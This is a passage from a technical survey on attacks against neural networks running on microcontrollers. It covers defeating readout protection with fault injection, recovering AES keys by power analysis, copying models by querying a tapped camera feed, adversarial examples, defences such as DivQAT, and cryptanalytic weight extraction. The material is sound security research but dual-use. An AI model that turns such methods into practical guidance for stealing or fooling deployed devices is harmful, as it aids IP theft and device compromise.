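Chip makers offer readout protection in levels. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (Obermaier, Schink and Moczek, 2020) describes the levels on the STM32F103, a popular Cortex-M3 microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, and on its imitations. At level 0, a debugger can read everything. At level 1, it can still connect and read SRAM, but not flash, and returning to level 0 erases the firmware. Level 2, which only one of the tested chips has, permanently disables the debug port. Since SRAM holds a network's activations, level 1 may expose some intermediate values even when the flash cannot be read.

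*TinyML Security* (2024) describes a further setting, PCROP, which puts selected code in a region that the processor can fetch instructions from but cannot read as data. It does little to protect a neural network stored in the usual way, because the weights are data and a program could not load them from that region.

Obermaier and colleagues tested the original STM32F103 and five replacements from three other makers. Every chip blocked a debugger from reading the flash directly, but they extracted the complete firmware from all six by other methods, with tools that a hobbyist can afford. For the original chip, an evaluation board and some wires were enough. The one chip with level 2 had no known flaw in its debug port, but they extracted its firmware after opening the package with sandpaper.

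Obermaier and colleagues exploited a flaw that other researchers had found, but it exposed only 89.1% of the original chip's flash. Gaps like that can make a program useless, but they would do less harm to a stolen network, because an adversary who has eight out of every nine weights could probably train the rest.

The flaws are in the silicon, so a firmware update probably can't repair them in products already sold. A manufacturer may not know which flaws its chips have. One batch that the researchers ordered as cheap STM32F103s turned out to be a competitor's chips with altered markings.

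These results cover one family of chips in 2020. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, released in 2024, has hardware meant to resist fault injection, and the company offered a prize for extracting a 128-bit secret from a locked one. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that succeeded despite the countermeasures, using voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults among other methods. One of the winners had built his laser rig on a 3D-printable microscope stage, according to Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025). *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest* reports that the company afterwards lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detection works and how much laser fault injection costs.

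Raspberry Pi then strengthened the chip. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used a laser to reopen the locked debug port of the newer version, the RP2350A4, and read a 128-bit test secret. The chip stores its debug lock in eight copies, but a single register can override the lock while the chip runs, and the laser changed that register. Firmware cannot fully prevent this. However, the setup cost about $250,000, and exposing the back of the chip requires destructive preparation. Plin tested only one chip.

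The attacks still worked on a chip designed to resist them, though at least one became much more expensive. The RP2350 is a single design whose maker invited attacks, so the outcome may differ for other makers' recent chips.

### Encrypted storage

Encryption protects the contents of an external flash chip only as long as the key stays secret. *Firmware extraction from real IoT devices through power analysis of AES* (Benvenuto, Palmarini and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an unnamed real device containing two microcontrollers and a flash chip. The flash contents looked random except for some repeated 16-byte blocks, which suggested that the data was encrypted with the standard cipher AES, each block separately.

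Researchers recovered the key from the chip's power use with affordable equipment and extracted the firmware. The method tests one byte of the key at a time by checking which guess best predicts the measured power. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the adversary tests 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

A more careful implementation can resist such attacks better. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi opened a second contest, for attacks of this kind on the RP2350's AES code, which splits sensitive values into random parts. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, and the company removed one of the defences to make the task easier.

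### From a dump to a usable model

A successful dump gives the adversary a block of bytes, and the work that remains depends on their goal. A competitor who wants to sell the same product can write the dump to an identical chip without locating the model in it, unless the firmware checks for something unique to the original chip. Someone who wants to compute adversarial examples or use the model in a different product needs the architecture and weights in a usable form.

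This is easiest when the firmware contains an interpreter, a general library that reads a data file describing the layers and holding the weights. Google's TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT, converts models into *.tflite* files (*The Weight of a Bit*, 2026). The format is public, and the file includes the scales that turn the 8-bit integers back into real-valued weights. An adversary who finds such a file in the dump has a model that is nearly ready to use. But *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that many vendors' interpreters use proprietary formats, which the adversary first has to work out.

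A compiled model takes more work to reconstruct, because the compiler turns each layer into its own piece of machine code and stores the weights as unlabelled constants. The adversary has to find out which bytes are weights, which layer they belong to and what each piece of code computes.

If the adversary knows the architecture, the search for the weights can be short. Suppose the 89,440 weights of Hector and colleagues' CNN are stored in one unbroken run somewhere in 1 MB of flash. The run can start at about 959,000 places. The adversary can try each one by running the network on a few known pictures and comparing the results with the device's outputs. Testing one picture at each place takes about 12 trillion multiplications in total, which an ordinary computer can do in less than an hour. The search would take longer if the compiler reordered or padded the weights.

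If the architecture is unknown, the adversary needs a tool to recover it. Earlier tools recognize the code patterns of particular compilers and fail on interpreted models, where the same code runs every network. NeuroScope instead identifies an operation from its input and output data, since a convolution, for example, transforms its input in the same way whichever compiler produced the code.

Wu and colleagues generated 1.2 million artificial input-output pairs for 12 common operations and used them to train small networks to recognize an operation and its settings, such as the filter size. They then ran the victim's program under a debugger, located the functions that process arrays, and recorded what each one read and wrote. The trained networks classify ten recordings of each operation, and NeuroScope takes the majority result. It then links two operations wherever the output of one is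 the input of the other.

On artificial data, the tool identified the operation correctly 98.1% of the time. Without a few simple statistics, such as the number of zeros in the output, its accuracy fell to 88.7%. The number of zeros helps to detect a ReLU that is hard to see in a power trace because the compiler has merged it into a convolution.

Wu and colleagues then tested the attack on real boards, with 100 attempts per network. On an NXP i.MX RT1050 without an operating system, they recovered the exact architecture of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, in all 100 attempts and that of the larger ResNet-18 in 92. On a Linux board from Texas Instruments, they succeeded in 99 or 100 attempts for each of four networks. The only errors were confusions between average pooling and max pooling. The RT1050 results are the relevant ones for microcontrollers, though ResNet-18 has about 11 million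 weights and would not fit in the flash of the boards described earlier. The artificial training data was also based on the assumption that the number of filters in a layer is a power of two, so the network with 40, 24 and 80 filters from the previous section might be harder to recover.

NeuroScope recovers the model's architecture but not its weights, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. It also needs debug access, so a working debug lock stops it. When no debugger can connect to the device, they suggest running the firmware in an emulator, but that requires a firmware dump.

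Knowing the architecture alone helps an adversary prepare other attacks. On a third board, Wu and colleagues found a proprietary classifier that seemed to be MobileNet v2, and attacked it with adversarial examples computed on a substitute. The classifier's accuracy fell from 74.4% on unaltered pictures to 49.9% with a ResNet-50 substitute and 37.6% with a MobileNet v2 substitute, for changes of the same size. They call the second attack "gray-box", although it assumes only that the adversary knows the architecture. Both substitutes started from publicly available trained weights, and the classifier's own weights may have resembled the public MobileNet v2 weights, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

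### Whether readout makes weight faults redundant

Even when the lock prevents a memory dump, the processor has to read the weights for every inference. Hector and colleagues' attack disturbs those reads, so it is of interest only where the adversary cannot get a dump.

However, an adversary equipped to disturb a flash read may also be able to defeat the lock. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes readout protection as a decision that fault injection can overturn, and prices the equipment at tens of dollars for voltage faults and a few hundred for electromagnetic ones. Defeating the lock is also far more efficient. Plin had to set two bits in one register to reopen the debug port, while Hector and colleagues' adversary needs separate runs for tens of thousands of sign bits.

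The objection is correct for the STM32F103 and its imitations, because cheap tools can read out the entire firmware. The RP2350A4 also supports the objection, because a laser defeated its lock, but that attack is much more expensive.

The objection is weaker for a chip whose lock is better protected than its weights. The stored lock is already redundant, and Plin recommends making the register that enforces it redundant too. An adversary would then have to cause several matching faults at once, while an ordinary flash read of a weight would have no such protection. The lock can also be hard to find. In Plin's experiment, the laser scan covered about 0.006% of the chip's logic area and found two useful sites, but choosing where to scan took many hours of imaging with a special camera, on a chip running Plin's own test firmware. Aiming at weights may be easier, because flash has a regular layout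 that the adversary can learn from a clone device.

None of these studies demonstrates such a chip. To show that weight faults are worth the effort, someone would have to try both attacks on the same locked microcontroller, and fail to bypass the lock but recover the weights by injecting faults.

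## Copying the model's behaviour by querying the device

An adversary who cannot read a chip's flash can still send the network pictures, record its outputs and train a substitute on the pairs, because a locked chip still classifies whatever its sensor delivers. On a server this takes only a short script, since the company running the model provides a query interface. A camera doorbell has no such interface, so the adversary has to build one using the wires on the circuit board.

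### Taking the camera's place

A camera module sends its pixels to the microcontroller over a few wires. The adversary can disconnect the module, or place a device between it and the chip, and send other frames instead. Huckelberry and colleagues did this with a second microcontroller that behaved like the camera. It received each picture from a computer, passed it to the target board and read the predicted class from the target's output pins. The target copied each frame into the network's input buffer, as it would with frames from its own camera, an OV7670 that delivers at most 30 frames a second. In this threat model, the adversary needs only temporary access to the device and makes no permanent changes to it.

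The targets were development boards, and a finished product could be harder to query. A person detector can report its result on one pin, but a classifier with ten classes needs at least four pins or a message on a serial line. Where no pin shows the result, Huckelberry and colleagues suggest inferring it from power use or the timing of Wi-Fi packets, though their experiment used pins. The firmware might also raise the pin only after several detections in a row, which would slow the attack but not prevent it. If it waited for five, each query would take five frames, and 50,000 queries would take at least 2.3 hours instead of half an hour.

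### Training the substitute

The extraction method, Copycat CNN, trains the substitute on the victim's predicted labels as if they were true labels. It does not require confidence scores or knowledge of the victim's architecture.

Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 unlabelled pictures to each of their two victims, the CIFAR-10 classifier and the person detector. They started both substitutes from public weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and trained them further for ten passes over the recorded pairs. They repeated the attack on full-precision versions of the victims.

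| Victim (accuracy) | Substitute | Fidelity to 8-bit victim | Fidelity to full-precision victim | Accuracy of the 8-bit victim's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier (84.3%) | ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier (84.3%) | MobileNetV1 | 83.8% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Person detector (85.6%) | ResNet-50 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 69.6% |
| Person detector (85.6%) | MobileNetV1 | 82.1% | 80.8% | 72.0% |

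Quantization changed fidelity by at most two percentage points, raising it in two cases and lowering it in the other two. A small change is expected, because rounding the weights rarely changes which class scores highest. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) similarly argues that quantization makes language models' answers noisier but should not count as a defence against extraction by query.

The person detector's 82.1% agreement is a weaker result than the CIFAR-10 classifier's 83.8%. Two models that each answer "person" half the time agree on 50% of pictures by chance, while two that choose equally often among ten classes agree on 10%. The person detector's copy achieved about 64% of the possible improvement over chance, and the CIFAR-10 copy about 82%.

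The same copy does seem to have learned the victim's mistakes. With only two classes, two models that are both wrong about a picture must give the same answer. Out of 1,000 pictures, the person detector gets 144 wrong and the copy gets 280 wrong. If these figures and the fidelity of 82.1% come from the same test set, both models are wrong on about 122 of the same pictures. The copy therefore repeats about 85% of the victim's mistakes and makes about 158 others. This may be because the victim tends to miss people and the copy misses them more often.

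The substitutes are also much larger than the models they copy. Even the smaller one, a standard MobileNetV1, has about 4 million weights, too many for 1 or 2 MB of flash. This doesn't matter to someone who computes adversarial examples on a desktop computer, but a thief who wants to sell a competing doorbell would have to train a smaller network and might lose some fidelity.

### Query times on three boards

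Huckelberry and colleagues measured the average time per query over 1,000 queries on each of three boards and multiplied it by 50,000. The results below are therefore projections, and they leave out the time needed to open the case and find the right wires.

| Board | CIFAR-10 classifier | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
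| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

On the fastest board, the camera's frame rate limits the query speed. At 30 frames a second, 50,000 pictures take 1,667 seconds, or about 28 minutes, which agrees with the half hour in the table. This rate is equivalent to 108,000 pictures an hour, three times the rate calculated earlier for an older Cortex-M7. On the slowest board, the processor is the limit, taking about a quarter of a second per CIFAR-10 picture.

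An afternoon with the device is enough in every case. A server's operator can charge for 50,000 queries or block the account that sends them, but a manufacturer will probably never learn that someone is querying a doorbell on a workbench.

### Adversarial examples made on the copy

These copies were meant for making adversarial examples that fool the victim networks. The efficient methods for making such examples require the slope of the network's error, which is how much the error changes when a pixel changes slightly. In an 8-bit network the output moves in steps, so this slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. The copies compute in full precision, so their slopes are usable.

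Huckelberry and colleagues used two such methods. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the substitute's error. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. Neither could change a pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the victims' accuracy under attack on 1,000 test pictures.

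| Victim | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detector, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detector, full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues does almost the same damage to full-precision networks as to quantized ones, so their results don't support their conclusion that it exploits vulnerabilities specific to quantized hardware. Attacks that search for adversarial examples directly on the victim, using its scores, work much worse on 8-bit networks, so the copy-based attack outperforms them there on CIFAR-10.

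They attribute the weak result on the person detector partly to geometry. With two classes there is only one boundary, so a changed picture cannot end up in some other nearby class. An earlier experiment suggests that the quality of the copy matters too. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) made adversarial examples on the full-precision version of a person detector and tried them on its 8-bit version. DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that works, lowered the accuracy from 91.0% to 69.9%, although the largest change to any pixel averaged only 0.02 of the full range (the limit of 8 in 255 is 0.03). Evidently, small changes can cross the boundary between the two classes when the adversary has a near-perfect copy. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks separately.

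An attacker who needs only a few adversarial pictures may not need a copy. Huckelberry and colleagues compare their method with the Square Attack, which tries random square patches directly on the victim and needs its scores. On the slowest board, the Square Attack would take 67.8 to 135.6 hours for CIFAR-10, 20 to 40 times as long as the 50,000 queries used for the copy. (For the person detector, their text repeats the 67.8 hours, but their table has 43.9.) That corresponds to one to two million queries. If these serve 1,000 pictures, each picture takes 1,000 to 2,000 queries, and making a copy saves queries only when the attacker needs more than about 25 to 50 pictures.

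Success rates from other papers are hard to compare with these because the permitted change per pixel varies widely, and a larger change makes success much easier. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found 12 that reported how well adversarial examples carry over from the copy to the original model. In those 12, the permitted change ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 of the pixel scale.

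### Whose pictures the adversary sent

Huckelberry and colleagues call their assumptions realistic. That seems right for access and output, but it is much less clear for the data. The CIFAR-10 queries were the victim's entire training set, and those for the person detector were about half of its training set. A real attacker is more likely to have a device that will label any input but no access to the manufacturer's recordings.

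It is also hard to tell how much the CIFAR-10 queries contributed. A network classifies its training pictures better than new ones, so most of the 50,000 answers were presumably the true labels. A useful control would be a second network trained on the true labels without any queries. Two classifiers with accuracies of 84.3% and 84.4% would agree on about 71% of pictures if their mistakes were independent, and in practice they agree more often because some pictures are hard for both. The 83.8% agreement is impressive only if the control would agree with the original much less often, and Huckelberry and colleagues don't report a control.

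An adversary who already has suitable data may gain little accuracy by querying the device. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier on parts of its training set, using the victim's scores, its hard labels or the true labels. The copies' accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases. They conclude that for an adversary with the right data, the victim is only a source of labels, and not always the cheapest. At commercial rates, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost $2,000 to $2,400. Medical data is one of their exceptions, since a specialist's labels cost far more. However, they measured accuracy, and fidelity matters more to someone who wants to fool a particular device.

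The amount of data mattered far more than the kind of label. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the training set and 92.1% with half of it, compared with the victim's 95.5%. Hector and colleagues' adversary has a similar share of the training set, 8%, and uses faults to make up for the missing data.

### Pictures from somewhere else

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the adversary's data: original data from the victim's own source, data that fits the task but comes from another source, unrelated data, and no real data at all. Huckelberry and colleagues' attack uses original data. An adversary who attacks a doorbell using photographs of visitors taken with a similar camera has data that fits the task but comes from another source. Oliynyk and colleagues call this perhaps the most practical case and also the least studied.

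An attacker who has tapped the camera's wires can collect such data from the device, since those wires also carry the camera's own pictures. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) assumes this kind of adversary, who takes over a device in the field, collects its sensor recordings and sees only the predicted class. The model in that study runs on a nearby server, but the reasoning about data also applies to a model on the device.

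*DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) has the most informative results on copying quantized networks with public pictures. The paper is about a defence, but it also reports attacks on networks with ordinary quantization. KnockoffNets sends the victim 50,000 public pictures. DFME (data-free model extraction) instead trains a second network to generate inputs, and it used 20 million queries. Both attacks read the victim's full scores.

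| Victim's task | Pictures sent by KnockoffNets | Victim's accuracy | KnockoffNets copy | DFME copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 41.5% | 14.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 49.8% | 65.1% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no pictures but come from the same larger collection, so the first two rows show the effect of related data. The copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier lost only five points. Surprisingly, pictures of animals and vehicles were also enough to copy a house-number classifier, while the copy of the traffic-sign classifier lost 43 points. The traffic-sign row may be unreliable, because Khaled and colleagues print results for two different quantization methods that are identical to two decimals under every attack, which looks like a mistake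 in the table.

The victims were ResNet-18 networks, which would not fit on the boards described earlier, and the attacks needed scores. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) used only hard labels, which is closer to what an adversary would get from the doorbell. They sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to a full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier, which would take less than three minutes at 30 frames a second. The copy agreed with the victim on 64.5% to 77.1% of test pictures, depending on which public network the adversary started from. Agreement was lower for tasks with more classes, at 40.2% for 67 kinds of indoor scene and 46.2% for 256 kinds of object. These figures are probably a fair guide to 8-bit victims too, because quantization made so little difference to Huckelberry and colleagues' copies.

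One of Raj and Varma's copies was more accurate than its victim, at 83.0% against 80.7%, but disagreed with it on more than a quarter of the pictures. Much of such a copy's ability comes from the public weights it started with, not from the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues complain that many papers don't mention whether the substitute started from such weights. Huckelberry and colleagues' substitutes did start from public weights.

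Image generators have made it easier to copy a model without real pictures. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted a generator with "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a truck" and so on, trained a substitute on the results and then refined it with hard labels from the victim. With 5,000 queries, the substitute reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against the victim's 93.9%. Older methods, including DFME, stayed near the 10% of random guessing with so few queries. But the substitute had reached 80.6% before querying the victim at all, so the first 5,000 queries added only about one point. With 200,000 queries, which would take just under two hours on the fastest board, it reached 87.9%. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) searched a generator's output for useful queries and report 52.1% agreement on house numbers after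 2,000 queries.

These methods need a generator that can produce the kind of data the victim model takes as input. Generators that can make a picture of a cat from a description are widely available, but there may be none for the vibrations of a faulty pump. Without a suitable generator, an adversary can learn from the victim's outputs alone, as DFME does, but the query rate then determines how long the attack takes. Twenty million queries would take nearly eight days on the fastest of the three boards and about eight weeks on the slowest.

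### What a hard label withholds

A hard label doesn't include the victim model's confidence. With scores, the adversary would know that a picture rated 51% "person" lies near the boundary between the classes, and could train the substitute to give it a similar score.

An adversary who sees only labels can recover some of the information in the model's scores by making more queries. They take one picture that makes the device raise its output pin and one that doesn't, blend them in 256 steps, and use binary search to find the step where the pin changes. This takes eight queries, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. But it locates the decision boundary only along the line between those two pictures, and a classifier's input has thousands of pixels.

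Shafran and colleagues found that scores gave the adversary some advantage over labels when it had little suitable data and made up the rest with very different pictures. The advantage shrank as the data improved. Returning only hard labels therefore gives the pump some protection, because good recordings are scarce, but very little to the doorbell.

Scores from an 8-bit network also reveal less than full-precision ones. Costa and Pinto estimated the slopes of a CIFAR-10 classifier by changing its input slightly and comparing the outputs. They found that 70.2% of the estimated slopes were zero in the full-precision network and 88.2% were zero in the 8-bit version. This hinders attacks that rely on small changes in the scores. Copycat CNN is unaffected because it doesn't estimate the victim's slopes.

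### DivQAT, a defence in training

If scores help the adversary, a manufacturer whose product has to report them might make them less informative. Khaled and colleagues build this into *quantization-aware training*, in which the developer trains a network further while simulating 8-bit rounding, so that it adapts to the loss of precision. DivQAT changes the quantity that this training minimizes:

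$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}\left(y,f_Q(x)\right)-\alpha\,D_{KL}\left(f_Q(x)\,\|\,f_L(x)\right)$$

Here *f_Q(x)* and *f_L(x)* are the scores that the quantized network and the original full-precision network give a picture *x*, and *y* is the true label. The first term is the usual training error, which is small when the true class gets a high score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two networks' scores differ. Because of the minus sign, training favours a difference, and the developer sets how strongly with *α*.

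Suppose the original network scores a picture of a cat 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If the quantized network gives the same scores, its training error is 0.105 and the divergence is 0, so the total is 0.105 for any *α*. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead, it still predicts "cat", but the training error rises to 0.511 and the divergence to 0.311. Subtracting *α* times the divergence from the training error then gives a total of 0.200 with *α* = 1 and −0.111 with *α* = 2. Since training minimizes the total, it favours the more confident scores when *α* = 1 and the less confident ones when *α* = 2.

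The next table compares DivQAT with ordinary quantization-aware training and with DCP (Deception), an older defence, by some of the same researchers, that alters the scores of a finished network. Each cell gives the victim's error and then the error of the KnockoffNets copy.

| Task | Ordinary training | DCP | DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% / 20.4% | 15.6% / 24.2% | 20.0% / 23.5% |
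| CIFAR-100 | 36.3% / 58.5% | 36.4% / 65.3% | 42.4% / 65.3% |
| House numbers | 5.8% / 9.2% | 5.8% / 18.4% | 9.3% / 21.0% |
| Traffic signs | 7.2% / 50.2% | 7.2% / 51.7% | 6.9% / 52.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DivQAT raised the victim's error by 4.5 points and the copy's by only 3.1. Khaled and colleagues describe the victim's loss of accuracy as negligible, with a maximum of 3.66 points, but they measure it against the original full-precision network. Compared with ordinary quantization-aware training, the maximum is 6.05 points, on CIFAR-100. DCP limited the copies' accuracy about as well as DivQAT on three of the four tasks and hardly reduced the victim's accuracy.

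DivQAT worked better in combination with DCP. On CIFAR-10, the two together gave the victim an error of 16.2% and the copy an error of 26.9%. Alone, DivQAT was strongest against attacks that generate their own pictures, because those attacks use the victim's scores to decide what to generate next. It raised the error of the DFME copy of the house-number reader from 6.6% to 84.1%. However, these attacks are the slowest and least likely on a microcontroller.

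Khaled and colleagues say that DivQAT may not be effective where the victim returns only the top class, and that they tested it only on images. A manufacturer whose firmware returns only a label therefore has no evidence that DivQAT would help, and using it may reduce the model's accuracy. To hinder an attacker who sees only labels, a defence has to change the labels. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* examines differential privacy, which adds random noise during training and so smooths the boundaries between classes. For a fixed number of queries, the copy fell further behind its victim, but the victim also became less accurate.

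## Recovering exact weights from queries and passive measurements

Two methods try to recover the victim network's actual weights, whereas a substitute trained on its outputs behaves like it but has different weights. In the first, the adversary sends carefully chosen inputs and calculates the weights from the outputs. In the second, the adversary measures the chip's power use or electromagnetic emission and infers the weights from these measurements. Storing the network as 8-bit integers seriously hinders the first method and may make the second easier.

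### One neuron, exact and rounded

Exact attacks by query use the same test as Liu and colleagues' architecture recovery: f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x) is zero unless a neuron switches on or off near x. To see how it reveals the weights, take a network with two inputs and a single ReLU neuron:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.5\cdot\max(0,\;0.6x_1-0.8x_2+0.1)$$

The neuron switches wherever the sum inside the brackets is zero, for example at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. To find such a point, the adversary compares the output at the midpoint of two inputs with the average of their outputs. If these values differ, a neuron switches somewhere on the line between the inputs, and the adversary repeats the test on each half of that line.

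At the switching point, moving x₁ by 0.001 in each direction gives outputs of 0.0003 and 0, so the test result is 0.0003. The same test on x₂ gives 0.0004, so the first weight is three quarters the size of the second. Moving both inputs together gives 0.0001, whereas weights of the same sign would have given 0.0007. The weights therefore have opposite signs and are in the ratio 3 to −4, which matches the true weights of 0.6 and −0.8. Since the sum is zero at (0.5, 0.5), weights of 3 and −4 require a bias of 0.5, which corresponds to the true bias of 0.1.

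The adversary still doesn't know the scale or the overall sign. The next layer's weights can absorb the scale, but a neuron with the wrong sign is on exactly when the victim's is off. The test cannot determine the sign because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ by z, a straight line, which the test cancels. With one neuron, the adversary could see which side of z = 0 gives zero output, but in a larger network other neurons also contribute to the output on both sides.

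Now suppose that the device reports its output in steps of 1/127.

| Change in each input | Exact results for x₁ and x₂ | Rounded results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 and 0.0004 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 and 0.08 | 8/127 and 10/127 |

With the small change, the signal disappears. The large change gives a ratio of 0.8 instead of 0.75, which isn't bad for a single neuron. In a full layer, though, a change that large would probably make other neurons switch too.

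Normalized scores are a further problem because the test needs the raw numbers before softmax. From full-precision scores, the adversary could recover the differences between the raw numbers by taking logarithms. This is impossible if the device reports 127 for one class and 0 for the other nine, as in Hector and colleagues' example, because zero has no logarithm.

### From raw outputs to hard labels

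Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov started the current line of work with *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). The largest network they attacked had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output, for a total of 100,480 parameters. Its first layer was the same size as that of Hector and colleagues' MLP. The attack needed 2^21.5 queries, or about 3 million, which would take about 27 hours at a camera's 30 frames a second. The number of queries would therefore not protect a device that returned raw outputs in full precision.

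The 2020 attack was less practical for deeper networks. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that it needed 2^17.8 queries for a three-layer model with only 1,110 parameters, or about 205 per parameter instead of 30. The attack also had to search through combinations of signs, whose number doubles with each additional neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the search with a much faster method and reported finding the signs of a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in half an hour on 256 processor cores. *Beyond Slow Signs* points out that this experiment covered only the sign-finding step of weight recovery.

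With hard labels the test is useless, because the label stays the same at almost every switching point. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first exact attack for this setting. The attack works only on networks with a single output, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It was tested on networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but these had at most four neurons, each with very many inputs.

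*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids the exponential running time. The boundary between two classes, such as "dog" and "car", consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The adversary finds a point on the boundary by bisecting between an input classified as "dog" and one classified as "car", then follows the boundary until it bends. The directions perpendicular to the two flat pieces span a plane, and for a first-layer neuron this plane contains the direction of its weights. A second bend caused by the same neuron gives another plane, and the two planes meet in a single line, which is the weight direction. Once the first layer is known, the adversary can repeat the procedure for the next layer.

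Carlini and colleagues report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. Their program used information from inside the victim, so this was not a complete black-box attack. They also did not count the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that sorting 100,000 bends by the old method would take 94 years for the first layer alone. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built on the same code and list what the code reads from the victim: exact slopes, the values of hidden neurons and the true weights of earlier layers. Even with this help, their copies agreed with two CIFAR-10 victims only 56.4% and 58.3% of the time.

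Chen, Tang and colleagues sorted the bends much faster. They also attacked a small digit classifier without using inside information. The classifier had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

| Layer | Recovered | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All neurons | 21 million | 8 days |
| Second | All neurons | 1.8 billion | 1.9 years |
| Third | 26 of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion | 5.1 years |

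The recovered weights lack their signs. The number of queries needed is therefore manageable for an adversary who sees raw outputs, but an obstacle for one who sees only labels and wants to recover more than the first layer.

### The first complete run on trained networks

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, present what they believe is the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep networks that needs no inside information. An earlier demonstration used an artificial network with untrained weights. Their main advance is in finding the signs. The older method follows the boundary away from a bend in both directions and compares the distances covered before a later neuron switches. This takes many queries, and the adversary must repeat it at 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

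Ito and colleagues find each neuron's sign from the bends they already have. The neuron's weights help determine the direction of the boundary only on the side where the neuron is on, so the angle between the weight direction and the boundary varies more on that side. With about 50 bends, the difference is usually clear. In a trained network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers.

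The complete attack targeted smaller networks, with 16 neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers, which Ito and colleagues trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The attack recovered every neuron except those that are always or almost always off. Each copy gave the same label as its victim on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs.

Those inputs were random numbers from a normal distribution, which look like noise rather than digits. High agreement is easier to reach if a network assigns most noise to a few classes, and agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower. Biswas and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove an attack recovered the weights, since networks with quite different weights can agree on nearly every test input.

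### Four assumptions on an 8-bit chip

Ito and colleagues state four assumptions, which they share with earlier work.

| Assumption | On an 8-bit microcontroller |
|---|---|
| The adversary knows the number of layers and neurons | Plausible for a public network, or after reading a power trace |
| The adversary can submit any real numbers | False for a camera, whose pixels have 256 possible values |
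| The network computes in high-precision floating point | False: weights, activations and scores are 8-bit integers |
| All layers are fully connected, with ReLU between them | True of some MLPs, false for most vision networks |

The fourth assumption is already weakening. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from hard labels, using 2.1 billion queries. At 30 queries a second, this would take more than two years.

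The second and third assumptions are harder to drop. A hard label gives only the predicted class, so the attack needs very precise inputs to compensate. If pixel values can be real numbers, the adversary can halve the distance between an image of a dog and an image of a car 40 times, locating the decision boundary to one part in a trillion, whereas 8-bit pixels allow only about eight halvings.

Rounding inside the network is a bigger obstacle to extraction. Ito and colleagues already have to distinguish real bends from false ones caused by small estimation errors, and the jumps in an 8-bit network would add many more false ones.

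### Experiments with limited precision

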